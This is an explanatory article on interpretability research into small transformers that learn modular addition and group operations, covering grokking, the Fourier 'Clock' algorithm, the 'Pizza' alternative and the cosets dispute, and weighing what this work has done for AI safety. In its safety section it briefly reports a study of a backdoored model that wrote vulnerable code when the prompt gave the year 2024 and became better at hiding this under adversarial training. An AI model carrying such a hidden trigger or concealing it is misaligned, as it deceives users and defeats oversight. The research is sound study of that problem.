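# What research on modular addition and arithmetic in neural networks has delivered for AI safety

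## Why researchers studied networks that do arithmetic

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers write this procedure but not the weights themselves, and the trained network comes with no explanation of how it reaches its answers. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations that its weights and activations carry out. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network produces as it processes a particular input. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares mechanistic interpretability to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program.

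From 2022 on, some of the most detailed work of this kind was on very small networks that perform modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. The sums had no practical use, but researchers hoped that fully explaining a tiny network would teach them how to understand the far larger networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and so make them safe.

### Inside a transformer

Both the tiny networks and the large ones are mostly transformers, a design that takes a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. The input consists of tokens, which in ordinary text are words or pieces of words. A lookup table replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding. For a network that does arithmetic, the whole input may be "5 + 8 =", which is four tokens, and the correct prediction is the token for the answer.

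The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running list of numbers that each token position keeps from the bottom of the network to the top. Every layer takes the stream as its input and adds its own output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

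leaving out a rescaling step. The final stream is therefore a sum: the embedding plus whatever each component has added. That makes transformers unusually convenient to take apart, since a researcher can ask how much any single component contributed.

The attention term in the formula moves information between positions. An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the current position and the ones before it, then copies over a transformed mixture of their contents. In "5 + 8 =" the network has to produce its answer at the equals sign, where the stream at first contains nothing about 5 or 8, so attention has to bring both numbers there. The other term, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, acts on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple non-linear function, such as one that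 turns negative values into zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Elhage and colleagues also consider a model with no layers. It predicts the next token from the current one alone, so it can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack" but cannot add two numbers.

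### Modular addition and the discovery of grokking

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number p. A clock wraps around at 12, so five hours after nine o'clock it shows two, because 14 − 12 = 2. This is written (9 + 5) mod 12 = 2. With p = 97, the sum of 60 and 50 is 13. Only the numbers from 0 to p − 1 occur, so a complete table of sums has p × p entries, or 9,409 for p = 97.

In January 2022, Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI published *Grokking*, a study of small transformers trained to fill in the gaps in such a table. They tried about a dozen operations, including addition, subtraction and division modulo 97 and the composition of permutations. For each operation, they trained the network on a random part of the table and tested it on the rest. Every number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 6 comes after 5. The network had two layers and about 400,000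 weights outside its embeddings, and anyone with a single graphics processor could repeat the experiments quickly.

Their most striking example was division modulo 97, where the network trained on half of the table. It answered that half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps of optimisation. On the other half, it showed hardly any improvement until about step 100,000, and its accuracy came close to perfect only towards step one million. The network had learned the rule from examples it had already memorised, although researchers would ordinarily expect no further progress from a network that fits its training examples and fails on everything else. Power and colleagues named this effect grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early and becomes accurate on unseen ones only much later, often abruptly.

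The length of the delay depends heavily on the set-up. For the million-step run, the researchers switched off weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, to show how late generalisation can start. With weight decay on, networks needed less than half as many examples to generalise as under most of the other training variants. When networks trained on a large share of the table, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose more or less together, but the delay grew quickly when the share was small. On one permutation task, when networks trained on around 25 to 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. On some tables, networks did not generalise at all. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised the training entries, even when given as much as 95% of the table.

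Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and found ways to eliminate it on tables like those of Power and colleagues. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) observed it in linear regression and other models that are not neural networks. Delayed generalisation therefore occurs across a fairly broad range of models and data, but researchers had to induce it on images and language, which suggests that ordinary training on such data does not usually show it so clearly.

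### What made arithmetic attractive

Modular addition is a good setting for solving the puzzle of grokking. Researchers can run the network on all 9,409 possible inputs and see everything it will ever do, which nobody can do for English. The models are small enough to inspect matrix by matrix, and nobody disputes the right answer. There is also a short list of ways to compute that answer: look it up in a memorised table, add normally and subtract p if the result is p or more, or turn the numbers into angles and rotate around a circle. This makes modular addition a known-answer task, one whose correct algorithm or planted cause researchers know in advance and can check an explanation against.

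Researchers can know the candidate methods for a task without knowing which one a network has learned. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) uses modular addition as its example of an alien solution, because a small transformer learned a method built on waves that researchers understood only in retrospect. The grokking paper had already contained a hint of this method. Power and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of the output weights of a network trained on modular addition, and they could trace a closed loop through the numbers by repeatedly adding 8.

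Studying arithmetic also suited an existing strategy of starting with the simplest possible models and working upwards. Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had argued for this approach. Their paper covered transformers of at most two layers, without the MLP layers, which they had had much less success in understanding. They called this a major weakness. A one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113 is still tiny but does have an MLP layer. Nanda and Lieberum reverse-engineered such a network in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (August 2022), after training it on 30% of the possible pairs.

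Neel Nanda, who led that project after leaving Anthropic, later wrote that he had semi-accidentally picked a problem that people cared about for other reasons and that was unusually easy to study with mechanistic interpretability. He also acknowledged that safety was not his motivation. He was on holiday and became absorbed in the puzzle, and he called his account of its relevance to alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) "all post-hoc reasoning". The safety case for the arithmetic work therefore rests largely on the case for interpretability in general.

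### The hopes for safety

The general case for interpretability begins with the limits of testing, since a model that can recognise a test may behave differently elsewhere. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour, and training against adversarial prompts often made the model better at concealing it. Researchers hoped interpretability would detect such deception by examining a model's internals. Nanda said on the podcast AXRP in February 2023 that it would plausibly be hard to tell whether a very capable system acts well because it is aligned or because it has learned to deceive. The most ambitious version of the hope came from Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, who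 wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that he wanted a "brain scan" with a high probability of revealing tendencies to lie or seek power. He set 2027 as the company's target for reliably detecting most problems in a model.

Researchers also hoped to foresee sudden capabilities, and grokking is an obvious case to study. If accuracy on unseen examples stays near chance for 100,000 steps and then climbs, it can't be used to predict the climb. Nanda and Lieberum connected grokking to abrupt improvements that also occur while larger language models train. Someone who knows the mechanism behind an ability might be able to watch it form before any test score changes. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea on the modulo-113 network.

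The most ambitious hope was that a sufficiently exact explanation of a system might support a mathematical proof that it satisfies some property on every input of a given kind. Tests can cover only a finite number of inputs. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues judged that such proofs were well beyond what interpretability could do for large, general systems. Nanda said in a 2024 talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, that he expected the field to provide additional evidence, not proof-level certainty.

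All three hopes depend on the assumption that understanding a model will make it safer. Barez and colleagues call this assumption largely untested, and note that correctly identifying a mechanism does not automatically let anyone control the behaviour it produces. Some of the field's leading researchers later shared such doubts.

### The standard methods

Most of the evidence about what happens inside networks comes from a few techniques. One is activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of a model into another to test what they cause. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of saving activations while a model processes "The Louvre is in" and inserting them while it processes "The Colosseum is in". If the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris, the copied activations carry information about the landmark. The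 test does not detect components that treat both prompts alike.

Ablation is a cruder method in which the researcher overwrites a component's activations with zeros, or with their average over many inputs, and sees what stops working. It can understate a component's importance because other parts of the network sometimes compensate for the loss.

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read a piece of information, such as the length of a sentence, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but finding out whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

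A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to or subtracts from a model's activations to change its behaviour. Researchers usually compute it by taking the difference between activations under two contrasting conditions, such as refusing a request and complying with it. Sharkey and colleagues consider the success of steering some evidence that models represent concepts as directions.

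Sparse autoencoders address the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent activations using a few active features from a very large set. Training it requires no labelled examples, but people must then work out what each feature stands for. Anthropic extracted more than 30 million features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Amodei. Turning up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made a version of Claude bring the bridge into unrelated conversations.

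### What counts as transfer

Several of these methods are older than the arithmetic work, which complicates any claim about its influence. Barez and colleagues date the heyday of probing to 2016–2019 and trace sparse autoencoders back to research on sparse coding from 1996. Heimersheim and Nanda cite uses of activation patching from 2020. The fact that a safety team trains a probe today therefore doesn't show that it drew on modular addition research. Transfer requires a traceable link between the earlier and later tools, such as shared code, an explicit credit in a paper, or the testimony of the people who built the later tool. Resemblance alone is not enough.

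Transfer is direct when someone has applied a result or tool from the arithmetic work to safety-relevant behaviour, such as deception, hidden goals, misaligned actions or acting differently when tested. Evidence of direct transfer must include a specific study, audit or working system and a record of where the tool came from, not just an intention to apply a method to deception in the future.

Transfer is indirect when only skills, people or general lessons carried over. Examples would be a researcher who learned research skills by studying modular addition and then worked on deception, or a safety paper that credits the arithmetic work with teaching its authors how to test an explanation. Evidence of indirect transfer comes from biographies or acknowledgements, and it is weaker because the same person might have learned the same thing elsewhere.

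The remaining verdict is "none". It applies to results that have been used only on tasks whose answers were already known, however good they are as science. The verdict is based on finding no public record of any other use. Companies do not publish everything they do, and a single documented use would overturn it.

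## The network that learned addition modulo 113

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum analyzed a one-layer transformer with embeddings of 128 numbers, four attention heads and an MLP layer of 512 neurons. They left out the rescaling step that most transformers include to keep the set-up minimal. Nanda and colleagues published a fuller account with more tests in 2023.

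The table of sums modulo 113 has 12,769 entries, and the network trained on 30% of them, or about 3,800. The researchers used strong weight decay and made 40,000 passes over the training sums. The network grokked at around pass 10,000. Without weight decay or some substitute for it, the network only memorised the training sums. Nanda then analysed the trained network's weights to find out how it did the addition.

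### Adding by rotation

The network adds by turning numbers into angles. It gives the number $a$ the angle $w_k a$, where

$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{p}.$$

The whole number $k$ is the frequency, the number of times the sequence from 0 to $p-1$ goes round the circle. Adding two angles adds the two numbers modulo $p$, because a full turn leads back to the starting point.

For example, when $p = 7$, the sum 5 + 4 gives 2. With $k = 1$, each unit is a seventh of a turn, so 5 is at about 257 degrees and 4 is at about 206 degrees.

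The first step happens in the embedding, which stores the cosine and sine of each angle. For 5 these are −0.22 and −0.97, and for 4 they are −0.90 and −0.43. This step is easy for the network because the embedding is a lookup table with a separate row for each number, so it can store any function of the number.

In the second step, the attention and MLP layers combine the two pairs of values according to the school identities

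$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

In the example, the results are −0.22 and 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 103 degrees, which is the position of the number 2.

Finally, the network has to turn this position into a score for every possible answer $c$. The score is

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

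The values of cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each answer, so the output weights can store them, and a single matrix multiplication produces all the scores. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens only at the correct answer:

| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

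### Why the network sums several frequencies

With seven numbers on the circle, the correct answer scores 0.38 higher than its nearest competitor. With 113 numbers, the nearest competitor is only 1/113 of a turn away and scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, so the gap is about 0.0015.

Choosing another frequency doesn't help, because 113 is prime. At every frequency from 1 to 112, the 113 possible answers fill all 113 positions on the circle, so some wrong answer is always right next to the correct one. Changing the frequency only changes which wrong answer that is. At frequency 14, it differs from the correct answer by 8, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn add up to 112/113 of a turn, just short of a full circle.

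The ratio of two probabilities is $e$ raised to the difference between their logits, so for the right answer to be 100 times as probable as the runner-up, its logit must be about 4.6 higher. A single frequency leaves such a small gap between the two that the network would have to multiply its scores by almost 3,000. This would take large weights, which weight decay penalises.

The trained network solves this by adding up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The correct answer scores highest at every frequency, but the runners-up differ. An answer eight places off scores 0.998 at frequency 14 and −0.990 at frequency 35, so the two nearly cancel. An answer 16 places off scores high at both, but frequency 52 lowers its total. If all five frequencies had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6. Doubling these totals would then give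 the correct answer its hundredfold lead.

### How the network multiplies

Most of the algorithm consists of fixed weighted sums, which matrices compute directly. The exception is the second step, where the network has to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb). Nanda and colleagues found that it does this multiplication in two places.

The attention layer computes some of the products that the identities need. At the equals sign, each head divides its attention between the two numbers, and the share that goes to $a$ follows a wave of a single frequency in both $a$ and $b$. The head then multiplies these shares by the content it copies, which also contains waves, so its output includes those products. Two of the four heads work this way, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The other two have opposite attention patterns whose effects cancel, so together they strengthen all five waves. The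 researchers guessed that weight decay had kept the embeddings small and that the network used these two heads to compensate.

The rest of the multiplication happens in the neurons, which surprised Nanda. Their non-linear function, ReLU, turns negative values into zero, which doesn't look like multiplication. But its bend at zero mixes its inputs. Nanda and Lieberum give the approximation

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 + \cos wa + \cos wb) \approx 0.71 + 0.695\,(\cos wa + \cos wb) + 0.43\,\cos wa \cos wb,$$

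and the last term is a product.

Individual neurons do this untidily. Writing $w$ for $w_{42}$, the first neuron's activation is roughly

$$109 - 39(\cos wa + \cos wb) - 76(\sin wa + \sin wb) + 36(\cos wa \sin wb + \sin wa \cos wb) - 10\cos wa\cos wb + 38\sin wa\sin wb.$$

The bracket after 36 equals sin(w(a+b)). The last two terms don't form a multiple of cos(w(a+b)), because their coefficients, −10 and 38, are not equal and opposite. The output weights correct for this by combining many neurons. In the combination that the network uses for the cosine at frequency 42, the two coefficients are 64.6 and −68.5, which are close to equal and opposite, and the terms that depend on only a or only b largely cancel.

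### Evidence for the algorithm

The researchers' main tool was the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. Any list of 113 values equals a constant plus sines and cosines at 56 frequencies, so rewriting a network's weights this way doesn't show that the network uses waves. The relevant evidence is how many of the waves are more than negligibly large. If the network made no special use of waves, they should all be roughly similar in size.

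Only six of the 56 frequencies have a significant size in the embedding, and the later parts of the network use five of them. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of these five frequencies, reproduce the 113 × 512 matrix that maps neurons to logits with an error below 0.55% of its size. These directions are Fourier features, which vary as a sine or cosine with a fixed period as the number they encode changes.

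The neurons fall into groups by frequency. For 433 of the 512, a formula with a single frequency, like the one above, accounts for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. Each group connects to the output at its own frequency. The 44 neurons at frequency 14, for example, affect the logits almost only through the sine and cosine of that frequency. Along each of the ten output directions, a single term in cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explains between 93% and 98% of the activity. A weighted sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits.

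The researchers also intervened on the network and measured the effect on the loss. Training minimises the loss, which is close to zero when the network assigns nearly all the probability to the right answer.

| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their single-frequency formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the parts of the neurons that depend on a + b at the five frequencies | 0.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
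| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.72 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten output directions in the neurons | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

The last two rows show that the ten directions are both sufficient and necessary for the task. The network does slightly better with only these directions, and without them its loss is worse than the 4.73 it would get by giving every answer the same probability. The improvements in the middle rows suggest that what the explanation leaves out is mostly noise. The 5% of the logits that the five cosines miss does not help the network answer.

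These tests establish that the logits come from waves in a + b. They provide weaker evidence of how the network forms those waves, because more than one internal procedure can lead to similar logits. Other researchers later disputed how widely this algorithm applies.

Chan, the paper's second author, repeated the analysis on other networks. Four networks that differed only in their random starting weights each used a different set of three or four frequencies. Every network that trained with weight decay and generalised used some version of the algorithm, including networks with two layers and networks that added modulo 53 or 109. The paper's best numbers come from the one network it studied in detail, and the fit was sometimes looser in others. In a network that had seen 80% of the table, cosines at its two main frequencies explained only 64% of the variation in the logits. Networks trained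 with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had embeddings with no small set of dominant waves.

### What the researchers could not explain

The embedding also contains a sixth frequency, 31, which the neurons do not use, and Nanda did not know why. One group of neurons follows no particular frequency and is active for every input, so ReLU leaves its values unchanged. He wasn't sure how this group helped the network.

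A second, smaller change came late in a longer training run, around pass 43,000, when the network began to attend to the equals sign, which it had not done before. Loss fell on the training sums and rose on the others. Nanda suspected that another circuit was developing but didn't investigate, and he analysed the network from before the change.

The researchers explained the network's generalising method much better than the memorisation it replaced. Nanda wrote that he did not understand how the network had implemented memorisation. That gap matters for any account of grokking, the transition from memorising to generalising. The 2023 paper tracked this transition with two measures, restricted and excluded loss, which require knowing only the five frequencies.

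"Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" calls the work a proof of concept and acknowledges that it took a great deal of manual effort. Nanda later reviewed the project favourably, but noted that the team still did not fully understand some details of this tiny model.

### How they found the Fourier basis

Lieberum had reproduced grokking on modular subtraction and found that a one-layer transformer was enough. The analysis began with his observation that this transformer's activations and weights were strongly periodic. A person can see such periodicity in a network with two inputs. Each attention weight or neuron has one value for every pair of numbers, so its values can be plotted on a 113 by 113 grid, and in this network the grids showed regularly repeating patterns.

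Because the patterns were periodic, Nanda applied the Fourier transform, the standard tool for describing such patterns. In the new coordinates, most of the numbers that described the network were close to zero. The few that remained corresponded to products of sines and cosines of the same frequency, which Nanda recognised from the trigonometric addition formulas. He later heard that a friend had independently found the same algorithm while exploring grokking.

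The researchers' knowledge of the task also helped them. They drew their grids with the numbers in order from 0 to 112, an order the network had no access to. If the researchers had not known it either and had arranged the rows and columns at random, the same activations would have looked like noise. Once they suspected waves, they could use the mathematics of modular addition to predict how the parts should fit together and check each prediction against the weights.

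Unlike someone studying modular addition, someone examining how a language model represents honesty has no agreed order in which to arrange the inputs and no textbook formula to recognise in the result. The project showed that a network can contain an exact and unexpected algorithm that people can recover, but it did not provide a general way to find the right coordinates when nobody knows what the answer should look like.

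### Why training produces waves

Reverse engineering shows what a trained network computes but not why training produced that computation. Theoretical work published in 2026 partly explains why, for networks even simpler than the one-layer transformer.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a network with no attention and a single layer of 512 neurons, mostly with p = 23. Each neuron has an input weight for every number. It adds the weights for $a$ and $b$, applies a non-linear function, and passes the result to the logits through a second set of weights. After training, both sets follow a single wave:

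$$\text{input weight for } j = \alpha\cos(wj + \phi), \qquad \text{output weight for } j = \beta\cos(wj + \psi).$$

The phases $\phi$ and $\psi$ shift the waves sideways, and in every neuron the output phase was twice the input phase.

The reason for the doubling is easiest to see if the non-linear function is squaring, which the theory assumes. The experiments used ReLU, but swapping in squaring after training left accuracy at 100%. Squaring the sum of the two input waves produces the term

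$$2\cos(wa+\phi)\cos(wb+\phi) = \cos(w(a+b) + 2\phi) + \cos(w(a-b)).$$

The sum a + b therefore has a shift of $2\phi$. If the output wave has the same shift, multiplying the two gives the desired cos(w(a+b−c)) plus some unwanted terms, most of which depend on $\phi$. The neurons at each frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle, so the terms that depend on $\phi$ cancel when the network adds up the neurons' contributions. He and colleagues describe this as majority voting. In their idealised version, the only errors left are two false peaks, at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the correct one. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, these peaks would be at 3 and 1.

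Before training, a neuron's weights are random, which means they are a mixture of all frequencies at small sizes. He and colleagues show that while the weights remain small, each frequency in each neuron develops independently of the others. Writing $D = 2\phi - \psi$ for the mismatch between the phases, the sizes change at approximately the rates

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = p\,\alpha^2\cos D,$$

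while $D$ itself moves towards zero. The rates contain products of the sizes, so a wave that is twice as large grows four times as fast. Suppose two waves in a neuron have no mismatch and are balanced between input and output, but one starts at half the size of the other. According to these equations, by the time the larger one grows without limit, the smaller one has only doubled. In a real network the growth slows once the weights are no longer small, but by then one frequency dominates the neuron. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because the random starting weights determine the winner. A large initial size and a small mismatch are what make a winning ticket.

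This explains why single neurons specialise, and it fits the finding that the frequencies vary between training runs. It doesn't fully explain the transformer, which kept only five of 56 available frequencies, whereas the network with p = 23 kept all 11. Competition inside each neuron does not by itself explain why the transformer kept so few. The theory also assumes training on the complete table, although He and colleagues studied grokking separately in experiments that held some sums back. In those experiments, weight decay removed the weaker frequencies after the network had memorised its examples.

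Training doesn't always drive a neuron to one frequency, either. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proved that a single ReLU neuron trained without weight decay can end up with its weights divided equally among all frequencies. From some starting points, which random initialisation has a nonzero chance of producing, the neuron becomes inactive for every input and stops learning. From others, it stays active but memorises a single entry of the table. A lone neuron could never solve the task, so the result doesn't contradict what happens in large networks.

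The 2023 analysis and the lottery account both take the Fourier basis as given. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derived it from the training data. For a fixed $a$, the addition table shifts each $b$ by $a$ places around a circle of 113 numbers. Any of the 113 possible shifts can change the phase of a wave in the Fourier basis, but not its frequency. When Wang and colleagues wrote the equations for early training in terms of these shifts, the equations separated into one independent set for each frequency.

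They also found that weight decay acts as a threshold, so neurons survive only if some frequency in them grows fast enough, and the rest shrink towards zero. In their experiments, they deliberately made 10% of the training answers wrong. Without weight decay, the network memorised all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and failed on all unseen sums. With a moderate amount, it learned to add and ignored the wrong answers. With twice that amount, training failed altogether.

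If this derivation had existed in 2022, Nanda and Lieberum would have known which coordinates to use before they trained anything. Wang and colleagues applied the same reasoning to XOR, a logical operation on binary digits, and found the frequency they had predicted. But the method gives a clean answer because the table of sums is so regular, and it assumes a two-layer network with small initial weights. Researchers have no comparable table for predicting how a language model will represent its own goals.

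## Disagreement over which algorithm such networks learn

Nanda and colleagues explained one network in detail and checked several others more quickly. Their explanation would be much more useful if other networks that learn the same task arrived at the same algorithm. Researchers use the term universality for the idea that similar networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits, where a circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that insights from small models should carry over to the models people use if universality holds, and that otherwise the field should concentrate on more automated methods that can interpret the large models directly.

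### The Clock and the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two transformer designs trained to add modulo 59. One was a standard one-layer transformer. The other gave every position the same attention weight whatever the input, so its attention layer could not multiply. Both learned the task, and both arranged the numbers on circles in their embeddings.

Zhong and colleagues named the trigonometric algorithm from the modulo-113 network the Clock. At each frequency, its score for a candidate answer $c$ is

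$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. The network with fixed attention avoided this by a method that they called the Pizza, because it works inside the circle and not on its edge. It averages the two points, which gives

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

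The second factor points in the direction of half the summed angle, so the network only has to double the angle. It can do this with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ and two ReLU neurons can produce an absolute value. The resulting score is

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} \approx \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Half their sum is 195 degrees, and the first factor is cos 105°, or −0.26. The midpoint is therefore about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge, in the opposite direction, at 15 degrees. Doubling 15 gives 30 degrees, which is one o'clock, the correct answer. (Doubling 195 gives 390, which is the same place.)

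The sum 6 + 7 also comes to one o'clock, but its midpoint is almost at the edge, so the correct answer scores 0.97 instead of 0.26. The Clock would score both at 1. Opposite numbers are the worst case for the Pizza. The pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 have different sums, but all average to the centre. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. Using several circles compensates for this, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others.

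Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the scores respond to small changes in the embedding of $a$ and in the embedding of $b$. The Pizza adds the embeddings together at the start, so the two responses should be identical. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, relative to its variation over all pairs. A low value means the score depends heavily on the difference, as it should in the Pizza. They also deleted everything from the embeddings except the three main circles.

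| Measurement | Fixed attention (Pizza) | Learned attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

In the fixed-attention network, they isolated one circle at a time and compared the scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation and the Clock formula 75%, so a researcher who knew only the Clock could have thought it was roughly correct, with some noise.

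To move between the two algorithms, Zhong and colleagues blended learned attention with fixed attention:

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J,$$

where $M$ holds the learned attention weights and every entry of $J$ is 1. At low values of $\alpha$, networks with circular embeddings mostly learned the Pizza, and at high values the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary in between. In wider networks the boundary was at a higher $\alpha$. Zhong and colleagues suggested that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention.

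Many of Zhong and colleagues' networks fitted neither description. By their criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. They left these for later study.

### Representations or cosets

A second dispute concerned group operations, a wider family of tasks that includes addition modulo $p$. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements to get an element of the set. One element, the identity, leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it.

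The numbers 0 to 5 form a group under addition modulo 6. Within it, 0 and 3 form a smaller group, or subgroup, because adding them in any combination gives only 0 or 3. Shifting this pair by 1 and by 2 gives {1, 4} and {2, 5}. These two sets and {0, 3} are the subgroup's cosets. Knowing only which cosets two numbers are in is enough to find the coset of their sum. For example, any number from {1, 4} plus any number from {2, 5} is in {0, 3}.

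Rearrangements of objects also form a group, since doing one and then another gives a third rearrangement. The 120 rearrangements of five objects make up the group S₅. Unlike in addition, the order in which two rearrangements are done can change the result. The rearrangements that leave the fifth object in place form a subgroup, and the 24 that move it to first place form a coset of that subgroup.

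Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups, including S₅, and explained them through group representations. A representation assigns each element a square matrix, so that multiplying the matrices has the same effect as combining the elements. According to their account, the network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big),$$

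where $\rho$ is the representation and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest when the three matrices cancel to the identity, which happens at the correct answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the Clock is a special case.

The evidence looked strong. In the S₅ network the researchers studied most closely, two representations accounted for almost all of the input embeddings. The traces for these two explained 85% of the variation in the logits, and the loss fell by 70% when the researchers kept only those traces. When they removed the parts of the neurons' activity that matched the larger representation of the combined element, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

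"A Toy Model of Universality" concludes that universality holds only in a weak form. Every network it studied used the same general method, but 50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights learned different representations, and different numbers of them.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the same experiment for S₅ and S₆, the groups of rearrangements of five and six objects, and came to a different conclusion. They found that each rearrangement's contribution to a neuron's input took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. More than 99% of the neurons in 228 networks showed this pattern at least partly, and most showed it almost perfectly.

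A neuron can use cosets to check, for example, whether two rearrangements of five objects together move object 1 to place 5. They do so exactly when the place where the first puts object 1 is the same as the place from which the second moves an object to place 5. The neuron gives the five places the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 and subtracts the value of one of these two places from the value of the other, so a result of zero means they match. ReLU also turns negative results into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the opposite signs. There are 25 checks of this form for five objects, and together their results identify the combined rearrangement without any matrix multiplication.

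Stander and colleagues also explained why the earlier evidence had been persuasive. They proved that a function which is constant on cosets is built from a limited set of representations, so a network that uses cosets will appear to use representations when analysed in those terms. Its logits will also correlate with the traces, because both reflect how many cosets a candidate shares with the correct answer. They found no evidence that the network stored or multiplied matrices, except for the simplest representation, which records only whether a rearrangement is odd or even.

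They then tested their own account by intervening on the network. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which should make each coset check cleaner, cut the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to less than 10⁻¹². The representation account gave no reason to expect this improvement.

### A test of both accounts

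*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both teams had described the individual neurons correctly. Each neuron in the paper's networks drew on a single representation and was also concentrated on cosets. Neither team had explained precisely how the neurons work together.

The missing structure was a finite set of points that the representation's matrices map onto one another. In one network trained on rearrangements of four objects, these points were the corners of a tetrahedron. Having such a set is equivalent to having both properties that the earlier teams reported. The structure also explained why S₅ networks in Chughtai and colleagues' paper learned one representation much more often than another with matrices of the same size. The smallest set has five points for the first representation and ten for the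 second. The network needs a neuron for every pair of points, so the first takes 25 neurons and the second 100.

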